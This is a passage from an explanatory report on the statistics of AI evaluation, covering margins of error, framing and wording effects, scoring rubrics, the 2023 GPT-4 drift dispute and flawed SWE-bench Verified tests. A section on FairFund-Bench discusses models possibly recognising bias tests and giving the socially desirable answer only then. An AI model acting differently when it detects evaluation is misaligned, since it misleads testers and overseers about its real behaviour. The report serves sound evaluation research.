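A replicate run (a second run with nothing changed on the tester's side) lets the tester estimate the variance within questions. Suppose each system's mark changes on 10% of the questions between the two runs, close to the rate at which GPT-6 Luna's labels differed through OpenAI's API in the medical study. For right-or-wrong marks, the variance within questions is half that rate, or 0.05 for each system and 0.10 for the difference between them. The total variance per question was 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, so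 differences between questions account for the remaining 0.0475.

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers per system | Margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 |

For the same number of answers, new questions reduce the margin of error more than repeats do, because they reduce both kinds of variation. Repeats are still useful when good questions are scarce or expensive to write. In this example, a second run would bring the margin below five points, so A's lead would become statistically significant if it stayed the same size. However many repeats were run, the margin would not fall below 3.0 points.

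Some published intervals count only the variation between repeated runs. In the example, five runs would then give a margin of 2.0 points instead of 3.6. The smaller margin is correct for readers who care only about these 200 questions, but most want to know how the systems would do on similar ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined this problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns, did not overlap for four of the sixteen neighbouring pairs of models. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for the software that connects each model to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all sixteen. Messing recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

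### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far assume that each question is independent evidence, but questions are often related. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and one error in interpreting the passage may make most of a model's answers wrong. Statisticians call such groups of questions clusters. The standard remedy is to calculate how strongly the marks within a cluster are correlated and adjust the standard error to account for it.

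Miller did this for Anthropic models on three public tests.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP the correct figure was about three times the usual one, while on RACE-H clustering made little difference. The effect depends on how large the clusters are and how similar the marks are within them. Suppose the 200 questions in the worked example came from 40 news articles, five questions per article, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.2 within an article. The variance would then be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the paired margin would rise from 5.3 points to 7.1.

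Results are clustered in the February news audit, which drew 25 questions a day in each region from 15 articles, so some articles must have supplied more than one question. Repeated runs also create clusters, such as five answers to the same question. A tester who asks 200 questions five times each and counts the answers as 1,000 independent results will report too small a margin of error. Averaging the five marks for each question and treating the average as one observation avoids this problem.

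The judge model that marks the answers and the exact wording of the instructions can also shift a score. Messing measured both effects in a test of AI safety and a task of rating political ideology, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large. (Other papers still cite an earlier estimate of the shortfall, 40% to 60%.) If the same correction applied to the worked example, the margin of 5.3 points would grow to between 11 and 18. A multiple-choice quiz would probably need a much smaller correction, because a program can mark it without a judge. A judge that is equally harsh to both systems also doesn't change the gap between them.

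Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Messing used a single judge and a single set of instructions to score head-to-head contests between chatbots, then checked how often the 95% interval contained the average result across three judges and five sets of instructions. With 100 contests, the interval worked reasonably well. With 2,000, it contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's scores. In the applications that involved a judge, using several judges reduced the error more than any other single change.

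### Repeating a run, a study or a conclusion

People who say that a result "does not reproduce" may mean different things. Repeating a measurement means taking it again under nearly the same conditions, as in Suzuki's five runs in a day. Replicating a study means carrying out its procedure again weeks or months later, when the systems may have changed or disappeared. Reproducing a conclusion means checking whether it still follows from the evidence, perhaps with a different but equally reasonable analysis, and may not require new answers from the systems.

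A conclusion can hold even when the numbers change. In Facchini's audits, the models kept favouring founders from elite universities, although the size of the premium changed. The opposite can also happen, as Sarkar (2026) found when he audited his own study in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* He had asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then measured how similar each model's lists were when it received the same prompt again. To do this, he divided the number of items that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, and he ranked the models accordingly.

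Sarkar then examined seven claims and assumptions behind the study, mostly by reanalysing the answers he had saved. Only the first remained strongly supported.

| Claim or assumption | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b gives the least repeatable answers | Holds: it stayed last in 99% of random resamples of the prompts |
| MiniMax M2.1 gives the most repeatable answers | Not supported: it stayed first in only 68%, and had completed just three prompts |
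| The ranking does not depend on how the analyst merges repeated measurements | Sensitive: another reasonable rule changed four of the eight rows |
| Results settle down after a certain number of runs | Depends on the definition: 50 or 80 of 98 cases settled early |
| Some DeepSeek and Zhipu models are inaccessible | Withdrawn: a 60-second limit in Sarkar's own software may have cut them off |
| A repeatable answer is a correct one | Not supported: the two measures ranked the models differently |
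| Others can run the study again | No: the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks |

These failures have different causes. The doubt about first place comes from too little data, and a larger sample might settle it. The time limit was a fault in the test itself, so repeating the test would not have fixed it. Sarkar chose the merging rule from two sensible methods but did not record the choice.

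One specialised study cannot show how common such problems are in other evaluations. But Sarkar could find most of these only because he had kept 293 individual answers from the models. If he had saved only the summary scores, he could not have rechecked much of the analysis. He also could not have retested half of the ranked models, because they were no longer available.

### When a later replication disagrees

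NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, it warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks or months later "will likely produce different outputs". It regards this as a sign that chatbots evolve, not that the audit was flawed. It gives three reasons: chatbots begin to cite newly published fact-checks; results vary with a user's subscription, location, language and chat history; and companies update their models and safeguards.

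The first reason is that the articles a chatbot can find change over time. A chatbot that repeats a hoax may find a dozen articles debunking it a month later, so asking the identical question then is no longer the same test.

However, the argument is too weak as a general defence, because a careless audit would also produce different results the second time. A mismatch alone therefore can't show that the chatbots changed. NewsGuard's point about users differs from the other two because it applies even on the day of the audit. If results vary with a user's plan or location, the original figures describe the accounts that NewsGuard used, and another tester could have got different figures the same day.

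The competing explanations predict different patterns, which a replication can look for.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The difference is within the margin estimated from replicate runs |
| The system changed | Runs agree closely within each period but not between periods, while an unchanged control model scores as before |
| The news changed | Chatbots improve on claims that fact-checkers have since debunked, but still repeat new false claims as often as before |
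| The users differ | Accounts with different plans, locations or histories get different results on the same day |
| The first test was flawed | Independent markers score the saved original answers differently, or a fault turns up in the procedure |

The margin of error depends on whether the repeat test uses the same questions. Suppose system A scores 84% in June and 80% in July on the same 200 questions. If 10% of its answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, the 95% margin is about 4.4 points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 200 new questions of the same kind, the margin would be about 7.5 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing such tests, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

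The medical study contains a small example of the second pattern. In twelve of the fourteen deployments, the labels varied about as much within a day as between the two days. The exceptions were the two deployments of Gemini 3.8 Flash, one through Google's own API and one through its cloud platform. In both, the model gave each prompt the same label in all five runs of a day, but the label changed between the days for one prompt through the API and two through the cloud platform. The full text of the answers followed the same pattern. Through the cloud platform, two answers to the same prompt differed 7% of the time within the first day, 1% within the second, and 52% across the two days. The service had probably changed overnight, although the model's name had not. A tester with only one run from each day would have seen that some answers differed, but could not have distinguished this change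 from ordinary variation between runs.

A first test can make it easier to diagnose why a repeat gives a different result if it includes a comparison that should find no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. If the procedure reports a difference between them, the procedure or its margins are at fault, and a later difference between two dates would be hard to trust.

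NewsGuard offers researchers newer false claims and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to check its broader conclusion that chatbots are vulnerable to fresh falsehoods, without relying on old hoaxes that fact-checkers have already debunked. They cannot use them to verify an earlier month's score, because that requires the original answers and the marks NewsGuard gave them. A researcher who wants an independent estimate of how often chatbots repeat falsehoods should choose the new claims without NewsGuard's help, since the company might, even unintentionally, supply claims that chatbots are especially likely to repeat.

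## How the wording and framing of a task change the result

The frame of a task includes its wording, any role the tester assigns to the system, the answer options and their order, and whether the tester presents cases one at a time or side by side. A score is frame-dependent if it changes when the tester changes only the frame.

A comparison can still be useful when the scores depend on how the task is framed. Suppose system A scores 80 and system B scores 70 under one framing, and the tester then tries a second framing.

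| Effect of the second frame | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems shift together | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| The systems shift by different amounts | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| The order reverses | 60 | 72 | −12 |

In the first row the comparison holds, although anyone who had quoted 80 as A's accuracy would have to correct it. In the other two rows the frame affects the systems unequally, which statisticians call an interaction:

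**interaction = (A's lead under frame 1) − (A's lead under frame 2)**

The interaction is 0 in the first row, 8 in the second and 22 in the third. Only the last two could undermine a claim that one system is better than another.

### The same appeals, rated, ranked and funded

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how much framing affects an audit for racial and gender bias. The audit used 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. Lukk wrote 15 situations by hand and gave each one five versions of how the person got into trouble, ranging from no explanation to a high-blame cause such as drinking. Lukk then repeated each version with names that suggested each combination of four racial groups and two genders (15 × 5 × 8 = 600). To keep the requests realistic, Lukk modelled their length and content on about 1.3 million campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe.

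Fourteen models from seven companies received these requests in three tasks:

- **Rate:** read one request and give it a priority from 1 to 5.
- **Rank:** read two, four or five requests together and put them in order of priority.
- **Allocate:** read the same group of requests and divide $10,000 among them.

The groups were either transparent or disguised. A transparent group for race contained four identical requests under names such as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In a disguised group, each name came with a different story. Lukk rotated the stories among the names across many groups so that no race got the more moving stories on average.

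When the models rated requests singly, they slightly favoured minorities, giving Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, though the interval for that difference just includes zero, and Black claimants were level with White claimants. All these differences are tiny, but the direction changed for Asian claimants, and the direction is usually an audit's headline finding.

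The allocation task showed a larger effect of presentation.

| Allocation task | Transparent groups | Disguised groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups split equally, race test (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Groups split equally, gender test (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap by gender | $25 | $102 |

An equal share in the race test was $2,500, so the disguised gap of $121 is about 5% of a share and the transparent gap of $36 is about 1.5%. The table gives the size of each gap regardless of which group gained, so random variation tends to raise the figures. It had little effect in the transparent groups, where most models gave everyone the same amount. Some of the difference between the two gaps may therefore be noise, although rotating the stories limits it.

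The $36 average also hides that the differences between models depended on whether the race groups were transparent or disguised. Nearly every model split the transparent groups equally, but xAI's Grok 4.20 did so only about a third of the time. If the other thirteen models had no gap, an average of $36 would mean a gap of about $500 for Grok. An auditor who used only transparent groups would have singled out Grok and missed the gaps that many models showed with disguised groups.

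The framing of a task can also rule out an answer. The ranking task did not allow ties, but models sometimes gave every claimant first place anyway, and these answers counted as invalid. Ties made up 6.8% of answers for transparent race groups and 0.06% for disguised ones. Lukk found that including them barely changed the ranking results.

One finding held in every version of the task. The models gave people whose hardship had an outside cause $469 more on average than people who had caused their own, and they gave that second group $691 more than people whose hardship had a stigmatised cause. Almost every model's ratings and rankings put the three groups in the same order. A test whose results depend on framing can still support a conclusion if the effect is large enough.

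### Why earlier audits contradicted each other

Lukk built the test because earlier audits had disagreed. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that 11 models favoured women and ethnic minorities in hiring. Salinas and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on similar tasks with an overlapping set of models. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) got both results for gender from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. These models favoured women when choosing among several candidates, but offered women lower salaries than men when setting pay for one candidate at a time.

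FairFund-Bench shows that auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same models on the same date. An auditor who asked for ratings would have reported a bias in favour of minorities, one who asked for rankings would have reported a bias against Asian claimants, and one who used transparent allocations would have found almost no bias.

This explanation fits the results of Nghiem and colleagues well, since they changed the format themselves. It explains less well why Gaebler and Salinas disagreed, because Lukk classifies both audits as rating one candidate at a time. All four audits in Lukk's list that found bias against women or minorities also showed the models single candidates, the format in which FairFund-Bench found a slight advantage for minorities. Other differences, such as the models' age or the type of decision, probably also affected the results.

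FairFund-Bench also can't show which part of the format reversed the direction. It collected ratings only for single requests and rankings only for groups, so the cause could be the switch from rating to ranking or the side-by-side comparison. An experiment that also asked for ratings of several requests at once would separate the two.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Four requests that are identical except for ethnically distinctive names look like a test for bias. Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect the test and give the socially desirable answer. They may have learned the expected answer from similar tests in training, without detecting the current one. Or equal shares may be correct when only the names differ.

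Lukk notes that the models almost never split the money equally when transparent requests differed in the cause of hardship (the median was 3%), so equal splitting was specific to race and gender. The third explanation also predicts this, since the cause of someone's hardship is arguably a reason to treat them differently, and a name is not. Lukk objects to the third explanation because a principle of equal treatment should not depend on how obvious the comparison is, yet the same models produced gaps in the disguised groups. However, different stories give a model grounds for unequal amounts, and a slight preference for some names can then affect those amounts, even in a model that never recognises a test. Lukk thinks that separating the explanations would require a model whose entire training process is public.

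Under all three explanations, a transparent test understates the gaps that appear in ordinary use, where requests differ. Which explanation is correct matters more when a tester compares systems. Lukk cites research suggesting that larger models are better at recognising evaluations. If they also behave better when they recognise one, an obvious test would overstate how well large models behave more than it would for small ones. A tester can check for this by running the comparison in both an obvious and a disguised form. Facchini's investor audit avoided the most obvious form by showing each model only one founder per request.

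Disguised requests are still artificial. Lukk's requests lacked the photographs, fundraising targets and donation records of a real campaign, so the $121 gap is not an estimate of what would happen on a fundraising site.

### Sentences that are meant to be equivalent

The tasks in FairFund-Bench differ in more than wording. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tried to change only the grammar. They gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each dilemma came with four versions of a proposal, and Elkins and Chun asked each model 30 times whether it agreed or disagreed with each version. They then converted the answers to a common scale, counting disagreement with "they should not rob the store" as support for robbing it.

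| Proposal | US commercial models: support for the act | Chinese commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| They should not do it | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| They should reach the goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not reach the goal if it means doing it | 61% | 49% | 97% |

The Chinese models supported the act more often than the US models under the first wording and less often under the second. For each model and dilemma, the study also measured the swing, which is the highest rate of support across the four wordings minus the lowest. The swing averaged 52 percentage points. It was 0 for Gemini 3 Flash, 20 for GPT-5.1, 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100 for the small open model OLMo 3 7B.

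The four proposals are probably not equivalent. Someone can reject "they should not rob the store" because robbery would be excusable, and also reject "they should rob the store" because it isn't a duty. This view is consistent, but the scoring counts it as a complete reversal. Elkins and Chun concede that the wordings may differ in what they imply, but they don't concede that this undermines the logic.

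They suggest that the small open models ignore the word "not". That would explain the second row, but then the fourth row should resemble the third. Converted back into raw answers, the figures show that these models disagreed with the third proposal 54% of the time and with the fourth 97% of the time, so the "not" clearly made a difference. The models disagreed with most proposals in every form, and a general tendency to disagree could explain much of the swing. Under either explanation, a tester who compares systems has the same practical problem, because the choice between "should" and "should not" changes the gaps.

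Gain and loss framings can give exactly the same information, as with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put 240 medical, financial, career and legal decisions to seven models in both forms. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. Most of these changes involved "uncertain", and the recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of cases.

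The rate at which answers changed between frames ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o mini, so switching from gains to losses would alter the gaps between systems. Ordinary variation between runs cannot explain these changes, because in a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 34.3% of the time between the two frames but only 7.1% when the same frame was repeated. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt, changes fell to 6.7%, about the level of repeated runs. A tester can remove most of this framing effect in the same way, but the scores would then apply to prompts that few users write.

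### Extra options in a prescribing test

Answer options can affect the result as much as the question does. Accuracy in the February news audit fell sharply when the researchers removed the options. In *Beyond Binary Audits*, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard (2026) added options to a test of opioid prescribing. They used ten descriptions of patients recovering from surgery, each repeated with eight combinations of race and gender, making 80 prompts. The original question offered a one-week or a four-week supply, and an expert had marked one week as correct for every patient. The new version added a two-week supply and "none of the above".

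Each model answered from memory and again with passages from clinical guidelines in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the one-week supply.

| Model | From memory: 2 options (%) | From memory: 4 options (%) | With guidelines: 2 options (%) | With guidelines: 4 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 67.5 | 95 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 58.8 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 10 | 96 | 56.3 |
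| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0 | 88 | 62.5 |

When the models answered from memory, their order stayed the same but the gaps between them changed. GPT-4.1 mini's lead over GPT-4o mini shrank from 80 points to 57.5. When the models were given guidelines, GPT-4o mini fell from first to last. Its first place had depended on a single answer out of 80, but its drop of about 40 points was too large for one answer to explain.

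The medical meaning of these scores is less clear. One week was always the correct answer, so a model that always picked the smallest supply, regardless of the case, would score 100%. The expert's label also comes from a dataset that offered only one week or four, and the expert might sometimes have chosen two weeks if that had been an option. Roy and colleagues consider the label still valid because the patient descriptions did not change. They ran each prompt only once and always listed the options in the same order.

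They also tried to find out why models favored the middle option. When they redefined it as a three-week supply, in a version of the test with added medical history, models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often on average. The models were therefore responding partly to the length of the supply as well as to the option's middle position.

### Is rigid scoring to blame?

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

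Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent fragility comes from poor scoring. Some multiple-choice tests take the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, rather than using a written response. Other tests search the model's text for an expected phrase. A change of template can lead a model to give the right answer in an unexpected form, which rigid scoring then marks wrong.

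To test this, they gave seven models six benchmarks, each with 12 paraphrased templates, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by a judge model that looked for the correct meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under rigid scoring and 0.5 with the judge model.

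The order of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Test | Rigid scoring, four open models | Judge model, same four | Judge model, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, both methods gave a correlation of about 0.96, because the rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions. This shows that the problem is rigid rules, not rule-based scoring in general.

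The middle column is the fair comparison with the first because both cover the same four models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, better scoring raised the correlation among those models only to 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the template. The figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, which probably stayed ahead of the open ones under any wording. Human markers found that Gemma 2's answer was right under some templates and wrong under others for 48% of a sample of GPQA questions, and for 27% across all six tests.

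Other studies partly support the reply. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, are less sensitive to the template. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent questions. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points across the questions, but the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

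The reply by Hua and colleagues has a narrower scope than its title suggests, because they changed the instructions and the answer format but kept the task the same. When Gan and colleagues turned the same stereotypes into four different kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once, and five of those reversals were clearly larger than chance would explain. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examined how a Llama model ranks countries. Rewording significantly changed 8.9% of the results, while changing the setting where the model was supposedly working changed 35.6%.

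A better scorer would not remove the effects of changing the task, adding options, showing cases side by side or describing a chance as a loss. In FairFund-Bench the models returned whole numbers, and the software could read at least 96% of the answers in every task. In the prescribing test, when a model chose two weeks, its answer differed from the expert's in substance, not just in wording. Wording can also affect the scoring itself, since *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the judge model's instructions can change which model comes first.

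Some effects of wording alone also remain. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and used a program to count the words, so no answer could be misunderstood. The table shows the average for nine models.

| Instruction | Answers of the right length (%) |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9 |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2 |
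| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8 |

In a related test of eleven models, the instruction "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. Few people would write such an instruction, so these reversals should count for little in a product comparison. The third instruction in the table is ordinary English, though, and the models scored 18 points lower with it. Unclear wording is also an unlikely cause, at least judging by human readers. All five people who checked the wordings agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12 points less often than with the plainest version.

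### How much each frame counts

When the order of the systems reverses between frames, the better system depends on how often people use each frame. In the third row of the first table, A scores 80 and 60 under the two frames, and B scores 70 and 72. Let w be the share of real use that resembles the first frame.

**A's average = 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w**

**B's average = 70w + 72(1 − w) = 72 − 2w**

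A leads if 60 + 20w > 72 − 2w, which means w > 12/22, or about 54.5%.

| Share of use like frame 1 | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65 | 71.5 | B |
| 50% | 70 | 71 | B |
| 75% | 75 | 70.5 | A |

A simple average of the two frames puts B ahead by one point, but this assumes that people use the frames equally often. Suppose the first frame shows applications one at a time and the second shows them side by side. An office that handles each application as it arrives should choose A, and one that compares shortlists should choose B, regardless of the average.

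The threshold is also imprecise, since it could lie anywhere from 32% to 77% if each of the two leads is off by up to five points. Providers can estimate w from their records, and a business can estimate its own w by sampling its requests. An outside tester usually can't do either, but can still publish the threshold so that readers can judge which side of it they are on.

### Choosing frames and reporting the interaction

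A tester with a fixed number of answers to collect learns more by spreading them across many framings of a task than by using one. Gan and colleagues compared three ways to use 200 answers per model. They drew on 360 templates covering 18 conditions, such as different tasks, roles and tones, and measured each method's error against the average over all 360 templates.

| How the tester uses 200 answers | Average error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
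|---|---|---|
| One template for everything | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random choice from all templates | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Near-equal numbers from each condition | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Random choice did about as well as the more careful plan, so most of the benefit came from covering many frames. The experiment weighted every condition equally and did not test frames outside the set, so it shows how to estimate the average over a chosen set but not how to choose a set that resembles real use.

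A broad sample also makes interactions hard to detect, because 200 answers spread over 18 conditions leave only about 11 for each. A tester who suspects a reversal should pick a few frames that matter to users, before seeing any results, and ask every system the same questions in each frame.

Under Messing's rule, a tester can average results across paraphrases that keep the task, content and answer format the same. These count as samples of one thing, so the error shrinks as the tester adds more of them. Switching between rating, ranking and allocating breaks this rule, so a report should give a separate score for each. When framings vary along a scale, such as prompt length, the tester can plot each system's results along it. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) plots five models this way and shows where their lines cross and the order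 changes.

Zhan and colleagues recommend that reports on wording give each system's average and worst scores, the gap between its best and worst wording, and the share of pairs that change order. A comparison of two products also needs the lead under each frame and the interaction, with its margin of error. An interaction combines the errors of two leads, so if those errors are independent and equally large, its margin is about 1.4 times that of a single lead. The 5.3-point margin worked out earlier for 200 shared questions would become about 7.5 points for an interaction. The interaction of 22 in the third row of the first table would be well above that margin, while the interaction of 8 in the second row would only just exceed it.

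## How the choice of scoring rules changes the result

Testers use a rubric to turn the systems' answers into scores. The rubric sets which qualities earn marks, how much each quality counts, how many marks a refusal gets, which answers are correct, and whether a person, a program or a judge model does the marking. Two testers with identical transcripts can publish opposite rankings because they made just one of these choices differently.

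### Right, wrong and declined

Suppose systems A and B are asked the same 100 questions. A gets 80 right and 20 wrong. B gets 70 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer the other 25.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 80% | 70% | A |
| Right answers as a share of questions attempted | 80% | 93.3% | B |
| One point if right, minus half a point if wrong | 70 | 67.5 | A |
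| One point if right, minus one point if wrong | 60 | 65 | B |
| One point if right, half a point if declined | 80 | 82.5 | B |

Let p be the number of points a system loses for a wrong answer, with nothing for a refusal.

**A's score = 80 − 20p**

**B's score = 70 − 5p**

A attempted 25 more questions than B and got 10 more right and 15 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses p points, A leads as long as 10 > 15p, so B moves ahead once the penalty exceeds two thirds of a point. A tester who publishes plain accuracy has set p at zero, perhaps without noticing. Whether A's extra attempts were worth making depends on how the system is used. A wrong answer does almost no harm to someone practising for a pub quiz, but a nurse checking a dose would much rather be told that the system doesn't know.

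Accuracy among attempted questions also has a weakness, because a system that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%. Reports should therefore include the share of questions attempted. The simplest solution is to publish all three counts, so that readers can apply their own value of p.

A rubric also has to state when declining is right. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent each version 100 requests that a chatbot is not supposed to fulfil, such as one for ways to make money illegally. GPT-4 gave a direct answer to 21% of them in March and 5% in June. It also answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March, but less than a quarter of them in June. GPT-4 declined more often in both tests, but most people would call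 only the first change an improvement. They would disagree about the second, because some users want a chatbot to give an opinion and others think it should have no political views.

GPT-4's average reply to the forbidden requests also shrank from 652 characters to 141, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. A count of refusals showed progress on these requests, but a rubric with marks for explanations could have shown a decline.

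### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The study by Chen and colleagues became famous for a different result. Its first version, from July 2023, tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. Confino's *Fortune* article, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…* (2023), reported the outcome as a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and the figures seemed to prove it.

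Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published a revised version with 500 primes and 500 composites. The percentages for each kind of number can be calculated from their breakdown.

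| Version of GPT-4 | Primes right (%) | Composites right (%) | Mixed set right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6 | 70.4 | 84.0 |
| June 2023 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 51.1 |

GPT-4's score fell by 95 points on primes alone but would have risen by 29 on composites alone. Even an equal mix is a choice, because only about 11% of the numbers in the study's range, from 1,000 to 20,000, are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the March version would score about 73% and the June version about 89%. The June version would score higher without doing any arithmetic, since always answering "composite" is right 89% of the time. The equal mix is the better test here because giving the same answer every time scores only 50% on it, which is about what the June version got.

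The March version may not have done much arithmetic either. Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on composites with no prime factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, and it did badly. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, about two thirds of which end in 5 or an even digit. A score of 70% is close to what a model would get by checking the last digit and otherwise guessing "prime".

Much of the difference between the versions also depended on an instruction in the prompt for GPT-4 to think step by step. With that instruction, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, roughly enough for a yes or a no. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version's score dropped to 59.6% and the June version's stayed at 51.0%.

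There was a similar dispute over the programming test. Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against its own tests, and submitted GPT-4's answers unedited. The success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to format code, and these marks stopped the programs from running. After the researchers stripped out everything that was not code, the success rate for the same answers was 52% in March and 70% in June. This removed the large fall, but with only 50 problems, the 18-point rise is near the edge of what chance could produce.

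Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the first version of the study because it did not check whether the code was correct. Chen and colleagues replied that the prompt asked for only code, so the extra marks broke an instruction. Both rubrics measure something that matters to some users. A company whose software runs the output automatically would have seen its success rate fall sharply, while a programmer copying code from a chat window would have had no reason to complain.

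Narayanan and Kapoor explain the results by separating capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat for the largest models. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, then shapes how the model responds to prompts. A lower score on one prompt therefore shows that behaviour has changed, but is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability. To show a loss, a tester would have to try several reasonable prompts and ways of marking, and find that none restores the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that users can suffer either way, because prompts and software built around the old behaviour may stop working. In slides from October 2023, they list construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models.

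### Errors in the answer key

A fixed answer key may be wrong, even though marking against one looks safer than relying on someone's judgement. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, which expert engineers screened before the release. A system reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

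OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, covering the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not ask for.

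These percentages apply only to the hardest problems. They amount to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, which would leave a system little chance of legitimately scoring much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a gap of a point or two between the leading systems meant very little.

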